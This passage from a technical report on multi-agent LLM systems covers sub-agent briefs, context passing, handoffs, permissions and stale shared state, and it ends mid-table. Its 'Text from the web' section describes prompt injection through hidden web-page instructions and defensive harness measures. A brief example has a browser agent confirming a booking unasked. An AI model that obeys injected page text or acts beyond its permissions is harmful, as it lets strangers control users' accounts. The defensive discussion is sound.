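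This is the closest test of a planner spending a shared budget according to need, although the model weighs the budget by judgement rather than by a calculation like ZEBRA's. The staged planner also had a different memory and a shorter context, so the gain may not come from how it weighs the budget.

### Training agents to keep to a budget

Smaller models may need more than notices of their remaining budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters a budget and told them at every step how much remained. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, the untrained 9B model successfully completed only 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the 4B model completed 19%.

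The researchers then trained the models with budgets that varied from task to task, and compared several ways of rewarding them. The last column below shows how far each method fell short of the best one at each budget, on average.

| Reward in training | Average shortfall in success within budget |
|---|---|
| Stop the run at the limit and reward any success before it | 7.6 points |
| Let the run continue, but give no reward if it goes over | 3.3 points |
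| Subtract a point for going over, even if the task succeeds | 6.0 points |
| Penalise both how often runs go over and by how much | 2.9 points |

Letting runs continue past the limit worked better than cutting them off, probably because the model could learn from going over budget. Subtracting a point generally made models the most likely to stay within budget, but it may also have made them give up on tasks they could have finished. Most comparisons used one training run per method, so the ranking of methods with similar results is uncertain.

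With ten steps, the better-trained agents made about 1.9 calls to the apps' functions per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 steps. They also adapted to budgets they hadn't seen in training. When the budget limited steps, they adapted to a different set of personal-assistant tasks too. None kept to its budget every time, so Lamb and colleagues say a strict limit still needs a cutoff.

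These were single agents controlling how they used their own budgets. A sub-agent trained this way could make better use of its share, but a planner would still have to decide the shares. E3-ORCH's cost reward trained a planner to use fewer resources in general, but not to stay within a total set by the user.

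## What does a sub-agent know when it starts, and what does it report back?

A sub-agent normally starts without having seen the conversation that led to its task. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's guide to sub-agents for developers, the planner passes only a written brief, so the brief must contain every file path, error message and earlier decision the sub-agent needs. Only the sub-agent's final message goes back to the planner. A harness can pass more in either direction, but the extra text costs money and can make the results worse.

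### Passing context down

A planner can give a sub-agent only a brief, a brief with selected findings, or the whole conversation history. Claude Code uses the term "fork" for a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the conversation.

At every step, a sub-agent rereads all the context it inherited. Suppose a planner with a 60,000-token history starts four sub-agents, and each takes ten steps. The table shows what their starting context would cost at Claude Fable 5.2's cache prices.

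| What each sub-agent receives | Tokens at the start | Total input over 40 steps | Price with caching | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brief alone | 500 | 20,000 | $0.02 | The sub-agent guesses at missing details or repeats earlier work |
| A brief with selected findings | 3,500 | 140,000 | $0.17 | The planner leaves out a fact because it didn't see that it mattered |
| A brief with the full history, already in the cache | 60,500 | 2,420,000 | $0.50 | Old results and abandoned ideas distract from the task |
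| The same, but with new instructions at the front | 60,500 | 2,420,000 | $2.86 | As above |

The last two rows differ because a cached history can't be reused when the text before it changes. Giving a sub-agent its own instructions and tools changes that text, which means paying to cache the whole history again. Sending a long history to a specialised sub-agent is therefore expensive, while sending it to a plain copy of the planner is fairly cheap.

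A cost of 50 cents is a weak argument against passing everything. The effect on quality matters more, and the evidence is mixed. In the small test in *AOrchestra*, sub-agents did best with selected findings and worst, or tied for worst, with the planner's entire context. But Yao's proof-writing agents did better when new sub-agents could inherit an earlier context. Those sub-agents were working on the same proof as the agent they inherited from, so most of the history was useful to them. A planner's history usually covers several sub-tasks, and a sub-agent needs only part of it.

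### A poor brief and a good one

Suppose the sixth shop in the bicycle example, the one with the booking form, is Harbour Cycles. A poor brief for the browser agent might read:

> Find out what Harbour Cycles charges to rent an electric bike.

The browser agent has to enter a date, so it picks the coming Saturday. It leaves the insurance box ticked, which is the default, and reports the day rate it sees. That price is real, but it isn't comparable with the other five, which the researcher collected for a weekday in July without insurance. The planner can't tell, because the report contains only a number. The agent might also press "Confirm booking" to see whether the final page adds a fee.

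A better brief for the same job would be:

> **Goal:** Get the price of renting one adult electric bike for one day from Harbour Cycles, using the booking form on its website.  
> **Background:** We are comparing this price with five others, all for Wednesday 14 July with no insurance or extras. The shop's ordinary pages don't list prices, so don't search them.  
> **Choices:** Use the same date. Pick a medium frame if you have to choose. Untick any extras.  
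> **Limits:** Don't enter payment details or confirm a booking. Stop if the form requires a customer's name or email address.  
> **Report:** Give the price, the currency, the date you entered, what the price includes and the address of the page. If you don't reach a price, describe the last page you reached and what it requires.

This takes fewer than 250 tokens. The date and the rule about insurance come from the planner's history, and the browser agent could not have inferred them from the website. The note about the ordinary pages keeps the agent from repeating the researcher's search. The last line makes a failed run useful, since the planner can answer the question that stopped the agent and send the agent back.

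Even a careful brief covers only the choices the planner foresees. If Harbour Cycles rents bikes by the half day, the browser agent has to decide whether two half days count as a day. The planner has some chance of noticing this decision because the brief asks the agent to state what the price includes.

### Sending results back up

Suppose the browser agent reads and writes 40,000 tokens while it works through the form. It could report in any of these ways:

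| Form of report | Approximate length in tokens | What the planner may lose |
|---|---|---|
| A summary | 1,000–2,000 | Qualifications, and findings that the sub-agent thought unimportant |
| Structured fields, such as price, date and insurance | 100 | Anything that has no field |
| A reference to a saved file | 50, plus whatever the planner opens | The contents, if the planner never opens the file |
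| The full record | 40,000 | Nothing, but the useful parts are hard to find |

The summary length comes from *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a set of notes on Anthropic's guidance, which describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens and condense them to this size. A summary suits open-ended research, where nobody knows in advance what the sub-agent will find. However, the planner can't see what was left out, so it may treat a confidently worded summary as complete.

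Reports with set fields work better than prose when the planner needs the same facts from several agents, because an empty insurance field is easier to notice than a missing sentence about insurance. But the sender and receiver have to agree on the format. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in CrewAI, a framework for building such systems, in which a manager agent sent a structured set of values where the receiving code expected plain text. A sub-agent may also drop a finding because the form has no place for it, and a free-text field for anything unexpected reduces that risk.

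A sub-agent can save bulky material to a file and report a reference to it, which keeps the material complete without filling the planner's context. Kimi K2.5's sub-agents did this with their video analyses. The planner needs access to the same storage and enough information about each file to decide which to open, so a path with two sentences of description is more useful than a path alone.

A planner can start with a short report and request more detail, so it rarely needs the full record in its context. Claude Code stores each sub-agent's record in a separate file, and the planner can resume most sub-agents with their history intact. The exceptions include two built-in agents, Explore and Plan, which run only once. If the price from Harbour Cycles looks too high, the planner can resume the browser agent to check whether the price included insurance. This works only if the planner detects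 that something may be missing from the report.

The harness can add information to a sub-agent's report. When a sub-agent reaches its step limit, Claude Code marks its output as partial so that the planner doesn't mistake it for finished work. Claude Code also scans the final message for text that imitates the harness's own tags or the start of a new conversation turn, which a sub-agent might copy from a web page. It adds characters that stop the imitation from working, without deleting or rewording anything. The scan doesn't check facts, so a false price in ordinary words would pass through unchanged.

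### How handoffs rewrite the history

In a handoff, the receiving agent needs more of the history than a sub-agent usually does, because it continues the conversation with the user. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, the receiving agent sees the entire previous conversation by default. Developers can change this with an input filter, a function that takes the existing history and returns a new version for the next agent. A filter set for a particular handoff overrides one set for the whole run. The agent handing over control can also pass data to the developer's program for logging, such as its reason for escalating a complaint.

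The SDK can also condense the earlier conversation into a single summary message. According to the release notes in *pypi openai-agents 0.7.0*, version 0.6.0 did this by default, and version 0.7.0 made it opt-in through the `nest_handoff_history` setting. If a developer had set no filter, each of these upgrades would have changed what every receiving agent read, even if the developer's code stayed the same.

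Other frameworks supply ready-made filters. PraisonAI's filters can remove all tool calls, remove system messages (the developer's standing instructions), or keep only the last few messages. Vapi, which makes software for voice assistants, lets developers pass either all messages or a chosen number of recent ones.

Each of these rules removes text by type or age, regardless of its content. Suppose a caller mentions in the second message that a disputed charge is on a business account, and the triage agent hands the call to a refund agent twenty messages later. A filter that keeps only the last ten messages will drop the account type. The refund agent may then ask the caller again or, worse, assume a personal account. Similarly, a filter that removes tool calls can lose an order number that appeared only in a database search result. Developers can avoid both problems by copying such facts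 into a short list that every filter keeps.

### Cognition's case for sharing everything

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, argued in June 2025 that most developers should not build multi-agent systems. *Context Engineering* (2025), a commentary published that month, quotes the two principles in his post, *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. One is to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages", where a trace is the complete record of what an agent read and did. The other is that "actions carry implicit decisions" and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results.

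In an interview published as *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan gives the example of a planner that divides up the work of copying Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One sub-agent makes the background and pipes, and another makes the bird. The background might look like a Mario game, and the bird might look as if it belongs in a different game. Both sub-agents would have followed their briefs, but the planner would have two parts that don't fit together.

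Passing the full history to both sub-agents would fix some of this, because the history includes which game the user wanted. But two sub-agents that run at the same time still can't see each other's choices, and they make many choices that nobody wrote down. One might measure height from the top of the screen and the other from the bottom. In ordinary software projects, Yan says, parallel agents end up with different coding styles, different interfaces to the same service, or two copies of the same function.

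Yan proposes running the agents one after another, so that each can read everything the earlier ones did. This is slower than running them in parallel, and on long tasks the record of their work eventually exceeds the context window. Cognition trained a separate model to compress the record and keep the important decisions. Yan presents this as worthwhile for a company that specializes in difficult programming tasks, but few other developers could justify the expense, and a compressed record can still leave out a decision.

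A better brief could have specified the art style, the size of the bird and the coordinate system, so the game example doesn't by itself prove that separate agents are a bad idea. But a planner that specifies every choice the parts depend on has already done much of the design work. The argument against separate agents is therefore strongest when the parts of a job have to fit closely together. The bicycle shop's sub-agents can also make conflicting decisions, such as whether to include insurance in a price, but the planner can correct a price more easily than it can rebuild half a game.

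According to LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems*, agents that read in parallel create fewer conflicts than agents that write in parallel. Agents that write have to share context while they work, and something then has to merge their output into a coherent whole. In the interview, Yan points to Claude Code and OpenCode, another programming agent, as systems that mostly limited their sub-agents to reading, for example to find where a program imports a library. Two sub-agents that only read can still return contradictory findings, and the planner has to choose between them without having seen what either one read.

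### The case for keeping records apart

Rahul Garg, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026) that the main purpose of a sub-agent is to keep material out of the planner's context, and that the time it saves is secondary. He reached this conclusion after a programming session went wrong.

Garg had four sub-agents working in parallel on one codebase in Claude Code. When the planner suggested checking on them, Garg agreed, expecting a short status update. Instead, the tool copied a sub-agent's entire raw record, tens of thousands of tokens of tool output and intermediate reasoning, into the planner's context. A second check did the same.

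The tokens cost money once, but the text stayed in the planner's context for the rest of the session. Garg thinks this was more harmful than the expense, because only the planner has a record of the reasons for earlier decisions, and it now had to find them among pages of another agent's failed attempts.

Two of the four sub-agents were working on the same part of the program, and each had to learn its structure from scratch. Garg concluded that one agent should normally handle tasks that need the same understanding, and now has the planner consider merging tasks before it starts five or more agents. Garg's advice is close to Yan's, although it starts from the opposite concern.

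In a later session, Garg found that isolation had also kept useful information from the sub-agents. The planner had loaded written guidance on coding and design, which Claude Code calls skills, and Garg assumed that its sub-agents would follow it too. They didn't, because a sub-agent receives the planner's active skills only if the planner passes them on. Garg considered approving every brief by hand but chose a smaller change. The planner now names the relevant skills in each brief and points the sub-agent to the file, without pasting in the contents.

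This evidence comes from one engineer's experience with one model, Claude Sonnet 5. Garg calls the argument about isolation a belief, not a measurement, and had no token counts for individual calls. The suggestion that the status checks used more tokens than all the duplicated work came from the planner's own review of the session.

Yan worries about losing a sub-agent's decisions, while Garg worries about keeping the rest of its record, so they are partly talking about different text. If a sub-agent reads thirty files, tries two approaches and settles on one, its record might run to 50,000 tokens. Another agent needs perhaps five lines of that, covering the approach it chose, why the other failed, and the names and formats that the rest of the program must now use. A brief that asks the sub-agent to list these choices would meet much of Yan's objection without filling the planner's context.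 It would not help agents running at the same time, because they would see each other's lists only after they had finished.

### One writer, several advisers

On 22 April, Cognition (2026) announced that Yan had revised the argument in a new article, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. Cognition says a narrower class of system now works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". One agent makes the changes, and others research, advise or review.

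After Cognition's coding agent, Devin, writes a change, a separate agent reviews it without any of Devin's context, according to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026). The reviewer starts with only the changed code and looks up whatever else it needs. It finds an average of two bugs per change, and Cognition classes about 58% of them as severe. Its context is much shorter than that of an agent that has been programming for hours. It also hasn't seen the user's instructions, so it can question an insecure design that the user asked for. Devin has those instructions, so it decides which of the reviewer's complaints to act on.

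These figures show that the reviewer finds real faults. ZenML reports no comparison with a reviewer that had read the full record, so we can't tell whether this reviewer finds them because it hasn't read that record.

Cognition also lets a small, fast model consult a stronger one as an adviser when it gets stuck. Sending the adviser a few selected facts worked poorly, since the weaker model might not recognise which ones mattered. Cognition found it better to send a copy of the full context with a broad question, such as what to do next. If the weaker model has never opened an important file, the adviser should tell it to read the file and ask again, rather than guess at the contents.

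Even with the full context, the weaker model limited the results. Cognition's SWE-1.5 wasn't good enough at judging when to ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help or what to ask it. The newer SWE-1.6 did better, but the arrangement worked best between two strong models with different strengths, and using two strong models removes most of the saving.

Cognition's products don't strictly follow the single-writer rule. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) describes a coordinator that divides a large task among several copies of Devin, each working in its own virtual machine. The copies write code at the same time and can't overwrite each other's files, but they can make incompatible choices, and the coordinator has to resolve the conflicts. According to ZenML, Cognition also hasn't worked out how one copy can report a discovery that should change what the others are doing.

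### Lost context in open-source projects

Yan's warning about lost information fits the faults that developers report. Rehman and colleagues collected 22,848 closed issues (resolved or abandoned bug reports and requests) from 21 popular open-source projects. They used a language model to select those that seemed to concern multi-agent behaviour, then checked its choices by hand, which left 944.

Problems with memory and state made up 14.7% of these, or about 139. Only problems with orchestration and execution, at 22.0%, were more common. Within the memory category, Rehman and colleagues counted 42 cases of lost context and 36 of inconsistent state, in which agents saw different versions of the same information. One developer wrote that "team shared context is lost whenever moving on to subsequent agent". Another found that the second agent in a sequence often couldn't see what the first had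 stored.

The 42 cases are an undercount, because the researchers classified some similar faults as orchestration problems. In one, the agents kept using the placeholder "example.com" even though a user had specified a website. Other complaints were about too much context. In one of these, an agent had to hold the output of several others, which made its input too long.

Most of the quoted examples are faults in the software that carries information between agents, so a better brief would not have fixed them. The harness can fail to deliver a date even if the planner wrote it down correctly. The percentages also describe what people reported, not how often systems fail. A crash is easy to report, but nobody may notice when a sub-agent guesses a date and returns a plausible price. Two projects, Google's Agent Development Kit for Python and Agno, supplied 28% of the issues, so faults in those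 two strongly influence the totals.

### When each agent holds part of the answer

Information can also go missing when the software works perfectly, because an agent doesn't mention what it knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested this in August with a "hidden profile" task, which psychologists have long used with groups of people. Four agents discuss a choice between two options, such as a hiring or property decision, and then vote. The facts they all share favour the wrong option, and the facts that would reveal the right one are each known to only one agent.

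To see how this misleads a group, suppose four agents all know the same three points in favour of Ana, and each also knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each agent knows three points for Ana and only one for Ben. Together they know four points for Ben and three for Ana, but they will find this out only if they all share their points about Ben and take each other's points seriously.

Anthropic ran 400 trials with each model. Groups of agents running on Mythos 5, its most capable model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models chose correctly in 17% to 36% of trials, well below the 50% expected from chance, because the shared facts favoured the wrong answer. A single agent that held all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could judge the evidence well enough, but the groups failed to combine it.

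The agents in these groups voted as equals, with no planner to combine their findings. Anthropic notes that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, so a planner with four sub-agents might do much better, depending on what it asked for. If the planner asked which candidate was stronger, four sub-agents with the facts above would all report Ana, and it would have no reason to doubt them. It would receive all seven points if it asked for every relevant fact instead, which would put it in much the same position as the single agent. Anthropic didn't test this arrangement, but the example is a good reason to ask sub-agents for evidence as well as conclusions.

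## How do several agents keep a consistent view of shared prompts, tools and environments?

Agents that start with the same facts can end up disagreeing because prompts, tools, files and web pages change while they work. Suppose two of the bicycle shops charge $6 an hour, and a sub-agent writes a tool that converts hourly prices to day rates. The first version assumes an eight-hour day and gives $48. A later version uses the ten hours the shops are actually open and gives $60. If the researcher uses the first version and the browser agent uses the second, neither gets an error message, but the planner receives different day rates for shops that charge the same.

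### Registries with versions

AgentOrchestra manages prompts and tools through its Tool-Environment-Agent (TEA) protocol, a set of rules for describing, storing and calling everything its agents share. Zhang and colleagues keep one registry for tools, one for agents and one for environments, such as a browser or a file system. Prompts have a similar registry. A tool's entry contains its name, a description, its source code, a version number and a schema that tells the model which arguments to supply. Each entry goes through a lifecycle:

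1. A developer or an agent registers the tool, and the system creates a working copy.
2. Other agents find it by name, or by searching for descriptions with a similar meaning.
3. An update creates a new version and keeps the old ones.
4. If the new version works badly, the system can restore an earlier one.
5. When nobody needs the tool any more, the system can archive old versions or remove the tool altogether, which also deletes its history.

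An agent that requests a tool by name gets the newest version unless it specifies another. This default can cause the bicycle shop's problem. The self-revising version of AgentOrchestra registers improved prompts and tools while tasks are running, so two sub-agents that start ten minutes apart could get different versions. A planner can avoid this by recording the version numbers at the start of a run and requesting those versions throughout. If an update fixes a serious error, the planner should redo the earlier work with the new version instead of mixing versions.

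The protocol also lets one kind of component take the place of another:

| Conversion | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent to tool | The planner calls the deep researcher as a search tool |
| Tool to agent | A data-analysis agent carries out its plan through database tools |
| Environment to tool | Browser actions such as "navigate" and "click" become a set of related tools |
| Tool to environment | Tools for editing, compiling and debugging become one programming environment |
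| Agent to environment | An agent that simulates a market becomes a setting in which other agents trade |
| Environment to agent | A game becomes an opponent that adapts to the player |

The first and third conversions give AgentOrchestra's planner its single interface for sub-agents and tools. Converting a browser's actions as a group also preserves the connections between them. A "click" tool on its own has no record of which page is open, but tools in a browser toolkit can share that information, and the toolkit can include the conditions that must hold before each action.

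### What the protocol adds to MCP and A2A

Two older standards cover parts of this. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), from 2024, gives models a common way to find and call tools and to read outside data. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A), from 2025, lets agents send each other messages and tasks. Zhang and colleagues present TEA as an extension of these standards. They say neither manages versions and lifecycles, treats environments as components in their own right, or supports the conversions above.

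AgentOrchestra also argues that TEA copes better with large numbers of components. When a planner searches a tree of categories, the number of choices it makes grows with the logarithm of the number of components, whereas a flat list of tools grows in direct proportion. This argument is based on the design rather than on measurements. The paper's ablation added and removed agents but kept the protocol, so the benchmark scores don't show how much the registries help.

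A registry also can't keep agents' knowledge of the outside world up to date. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that protocols of this kind standardise how agents connect and call tools, but leave each application to reconcile conflicting data. Two agents using the same version of a file-editing tool can still overwrite each other's work.

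### What each agent may do

A tool allowlist limits what an agent can change, but only coarsely, because one tool can often do many things. A browser can read a price or buy a bicycle, and a command line can do almost anything. A useful permission therefore also specifies what the tool may act on and how. The bicycle shop's analyser might be allowed to read the rental spreadsheet, but not to edit it or to open the payroll file in the same folder.

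A sub-agent should have only the permissions its task requires, because it may misread its brief or make a mistake, and its permissions determine how much damage it can do. The planner may need access to the owner's email, files and browser during a job. If it gives all of that access to every sub-agent, the one that looks up opening hours could delete a file by mistake. Permissions should also end when the sub-task does.

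An agent can get around its allowlist by delegating. If the analyser has no browser but can call the browser agent as a tool, it can still get a form submitted. The harness should therefore apply the analyser's limits to any agent the analyser calls.

The harness is also a better place to enforce limits than the prompt. An instruction in the brief not to confirm a booking works only if the browser agent follows it. The harness can't always identify the button that confirms a booking, but it can start the browser without a saved payment card.

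Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*, note that frameworks have no standard rules for whether one agent can read another's long-term memory or write to it, or for whether permission covers a whole document or a single record.

### Text from the web

A browser agent reads text written by strangers. A page might contain a sentence telling AI agents to ignore their instructions and open another site, perhaps in white letters on a white background. This is called prompt injection, and it can work because a model receives its instructions and the page as one stream of text.

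The risk grows when the browser agent reports back, since the planner usually has wider permissions. If the report quotes the sentence and the planner follows it, a stranger's text can control what happens in the owner's email account. The planner should therefore treat text from a web page only as evidence of what the page contains, never as a request to act on. The harness can mark quoted text as coming from outside. It can also limit the report to set fields and check that the price is a number and the link leads to the shop's own site.

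Even with these measures, a model may still follow a well-disguised instruction. Narrow permissions limit the harm if it does, and actions such as making payments or sending email should require the user's approval.

### How a view goes stale

Even when the tools match and the permissions are right, an agent can act on a fact that is no longer true. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, use the example of an online shop with a minimum order for free shipping. With two agents, it goes like this:

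1. Agent A reads the settings file, which puts the minimum at 100. The harness adds this to A's context.
2. Agent B lowers the minimum to 50 in the file.
3. A has to decide whether an order of 60 ships free. It finds the figure of 100 in its context and answers no, although the correct answer is now yes.

A has no sign that the figure is out of date, and it rereads the old value at every later step. Liu and colleagues call a tool result stale if it is still in the context but differs from what the same read would return now.

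Databases have had this problem for decades, but agents make it worse because they are slow. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that a tool call often takes milliseconds while the model's reasoning takes seconds or minutes, which gives other agents time to change something. They also describe a related fault, the lost update, in which two agents read the same file and each saves the whole file after editing it. If one agent speeds up a function and the other repairs a different one, the second save erases the first agent's work.

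### Five remedies

Agents can work in **separate workspaces**, each with its own copy of the files, and the system merges the copies afterwards. Version-control software such as Git flags places where two agents changed the same lines, so this catches most lost updates. It doesn't catch the shipping error, because A's new code and B's new setting are in different files and merge without a conflict. Only a later test could show that they are inconsistent. Yang and colleagues cite results for a programming system called CAID, which scored 63.3% when its agents had separate workspaces and 55.5% when they didn't. A single agent scored 57.2%, so using several agents improved the score only when they had separate workspaces.

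**Locks.** Agent A locks the settings file before reading it and keeps the lock until its task is finished, so agent B has to wait. This prevents the stale view, but B may wait for minutes while A's model reasons. Two agents can also deadlock, with each holding a lock that the other needs. One then has to release its locks and usually discard its work.

A system can let **only one agent change the files**, as in Cognition's rule, and have the others send it their requests. This prevents agents from overwriting each other's changes. But agent A may still have the old minimum after the writer has changed it, so the agents that read the files need another remedy too.

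**Version checks.** Every read returns a version number along with the value. Suppose A reads the settings file at version 7, and B then edits it, which moves it to version 8. When A tries to change the file, it sends the number 7 with the change. The system refuses the change because the file is no longer at version 7, and A has to read the file again. The check must cover everything the change depends on. If A is using the settings to write a customer notice in another file, checking only the notice's version would let the wrong minimum through.

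With **notices of change**, the harness records what each agent has read. When B changes the settings, the harness adds a message to A's context, and A decides what to redo. No agent has to wait, and A can keep any work that doesn't depend on the minimum. However, A may misjudge the notice or receive it after acting.

### Why a dependency graph is not enough

A planner can use a dependency graph to order its sub-tasks, but the graph includes only the dependencies the planner identified. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. One agent removes an outdated option from a component, and then three others update the code that uses it. The first agent also deletes a stored value that the option used. Debugging code assigned to one of the other three agents reads this value, but that dependency was missing from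 the planner's graph. The merged program fails even though the agents ran in the right order.

Mraz and colleagues tested this task with a handwritten plan, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Running the sub-tasks in sequence worked every time. Running them in parallel while respecting the graph took about 40% less time but saved no tokens, and it caused stale reads and overwritten files. The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planner to find the missing dependencies. The repaired plan worked and was 1.23 times as fast as the sequential run.

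That speed-up disappears if the planner needs a failed run to find the dependencies. The failed run took about 60% of the sequential time and the repaired run about 81%, so together they would take about 40% longer than doing the work once in sequence. The approach saves time if the planner can keep finished work from the failed run or reuse the plan.

Three other tasks involved repairing software faults. In the easiest, the instructions listed the files to fix. Agents recovered from each other's errors even without coordination, and ran up to 2.4 times as fast. In the two harder tasks, the planners misdiagnosed the fault, and the plan failed whatever order the agents ran in. Four tasks are too few to show how common each case is.

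Mraz and colleagues propose that the harness record each sub-task's footprint, meaning everything it reads and writes. Two sub-tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes, and the harness can put them in order even if the planner didn't identify the connection.

### CoAgent

In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system around notices of change. They start from an error they measured on a live cluster of computers running a hotel-booking service. A faulty update had left three of the service's programs on a bad version.

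1. Agent A, whose task is to repair the programs, lists everything on the cluster and finds the three.
2. Agent B, whose task is to prepare a test copy of one program for its next release, reads which version that program uses. It is still the bad one.
3. B creates the test copy with the bad version.
4. A repairs the three programs on its list, which doesn't include the new copy.

Both agents report success, but the bad version is still there, and the next release will send customers to it. If either agent had finished before the other started, the result would have been correct. The agents never wrote to the same object, so giving each one its own part of the system to change wouldn't have helped. They also couldn't have worked on separate copies, because a running cluster can't be copied and merged like a folder of files.

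The goal that Lyu and colleagues set is serialisability, a standard from database theory. Agents may run at the same time, but the result must match what they would have produced by running one after another in some order. CoAgent fixes that order before the agents start, by giving each one a rank, and then applies three rules:

- **Reads.** An agent sees changes by agents ranked before it and not by those ranked after it. For files, the system can keep old copies. For a list of running programs, it can save the output after every change.
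- **Writes.** A change takes effect immediately, but the tool must first store whatever it would need to undo it. Before deleting a database, for example, it saves the contents. If an earlier-ranked agent then changes the same thing, the system undoes the later-ranked change, makes the earlier one, and puts the later one back or asks its agent whether to retry.
- **Notices.** If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the later agent gets a notice and repairs the work that depended on it.

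The ranks prevent an endless exchange of corrections. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8, one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. Both read 8 and write 4. If each is then notified of the other's change, both write 2, then 1, and so on. With ranks, only the second agent is notified. The first leaves *x* at 4, the second corrects *y* to 2, and both stop. Anthropic describes a similar loop in systems where agents share a store of findings and keep responding to each other's entries. It recommends a time limit, a rule that stops work when nothing new appears, or an agent that decides when to stop.

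Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email or making a payment. CoAgent holds these until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

The table shows how different methods handled the cluster example:

| Method | Time | Final state | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct | |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong | The test copy kept the bad version |
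| Locks | 53.1 s | Correct | The agents deadlocked, and B had to start again |
| Version check at the end, with a restart if anything changed | 63.7 s | Correct | B discarded about 32 seconds of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct | B received a notice and changed one setting |

Lyu and colleagues ran ten such pairs of tasks ten times each, using DeepSeek V4 Flash. Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly. CoAgent's correctness was within 5% of that achieved by running the agents in turn, and it was 1.4 times as fast but used 15% more tokens. Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as taking turns and averaged 0.81 deadlocks per run. Checking for conflicts at the end was slower than taking turns and used 83% more tokens, because agents read so widely at the start that almost any change forced a restart.

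CoAgent's guarantee depends on the model judging each notice correctly, which it failed to do in five of the hundred runs. Every pair of tasks in the tests was designed to conflict, so the results reflect worst cases rather than typical workloads. The paper's definition of correctness covers agents working as equals, not a planner's sub-agents. A planner could use its dependency graph to assign the ranks, but this is untested.

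CoAgent can only track tools that declare what they read and change, which a general command line doesn't. A separate agent, which can read the whole system but can't change it, builds such tools on request. It built 25 tools over 71 cluster-repair tasks. The agent using them completed 63 of the tasks, while an agent with an ordinary command line completed 45. In total, the work also took 20% less time and cost 14% less. This is evidence that a narrow set of tools can improve an agent's work as well as make it safer, but it isn't evidence about concurrency. The tools also carried over lessons from earlier tasks, which the command-line agent didn't have. For instance, a tool that lists network ports is a hint to check them.

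### Borrowing from processor caches

Agents also need a cheap way to keep their copies of a document current. The simplest is to send everyone the whole document at every step. With five agents, fifty steps and a plan of 8,192 tokens, that comes to 2,048,000 tokens, most of them unchanged text. Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, adapts a solution from computer processors, whose cores keep their own copies of data from a common memory. Each agent's copy of a document is in one of four states:

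- **Shared:** the copy is current, and other agents may have one too.
- **Exclusive:** this agent has the only valid copy and may change it.
- **Modified:** this agent has changed its copy but hasn't yet published the change.
- **Invalid:** the copy is out of date, and the agent must fetch the document again before using it.

An agent that wants to change a document asks a central service for exclusive use of it. The service marks the other agents' copies invalid, and the agent makes its change and publishes it as a new version. The other agents fetch the new text only when they next need it, so they fetch it once even if the document has changed several times in between.

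Exclusive use expires after 30 seconds by default, so that a crashed agent can't block the others forever. But Parakhin found that when a model took more than 20 seconds to respond, the service sometimes cancelled a valid change before the model had finished writing it.

For *n* agents taking *S* steps, with a document that changes in a fraction *V* of the steps, the share of tokens saved is at least

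1 − *n*/*S* − *V*

With four agents, 40 steps and changes in 5% of steps, the formula gives a saving of 1 − 0.10 − 0.05, or 85%. In simulations with three documents of 4,096 tokens, the saving was 95.0%. When documents changed in half of the steps, the formula gave 40%, while the simulated saving was 84.2%.

These savings are relative to a very wasteful baseline. Suppose the system resent a document only when it changed. In the 5% case, each document changes about twice, so the system would send four copies at the start and three more after each change, or ten in all. For three documents, that is about 123,000 tokens, already 94% less than the baseline's 1.98 million, so the cache rules add almost nothing. They matter more when documents change often. In the 50% case, the same calculation gives a saving of about 60%, well short of the 84% saved with the cache rules.

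The best time to mark copies invalid also depends on how agents use documents. Parakhin recommends waiting until a change is complete. But when agents held only a reference to a document and opened it as needed, waiting used about 341,000 tokens, compared with 17,000 for updating the copies immediately. Many planner systems pass references to files this way. All of these figures come from a simulation that used no language models and relied on Parakhin's own estimates of how often agents read and write.

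These rules also don't address a difference between processors and agents. A processor replaces the old value in its cache, but when an agent fetches a new version of a document, the harness normally adds it to the end of the context and leaves the old version where the model can still read it.

### Repairing the context

Liu and colleagues built Concord, a system that corrects outdated tool results directly in an agent's context. It links each result to the file it came from, the file's version, and the lines the agent read. When the file changes, Concord finds every result that came from the changed lines. It edits the old result in place if the change is small; otherwise, it removes the result and tells the agent to reread the file.

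To test this, they took 40 questions from HotpotQA and saved the source documents as files. Before each run, they changed a fact in the files, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent had read the false version, a script restored the true one. The agent answered correctly only if it stopped relying on what it had read. They compared Concord with doing nothing, with an alert that a file had changed, and with a tool that showed the exact changes, which the agent had to use before answering.

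| Method | Correct with Claude Sonnet 5 | Correct with GLM 5.2 | Correct with DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 590,000 |
| Alert | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 610,000 |
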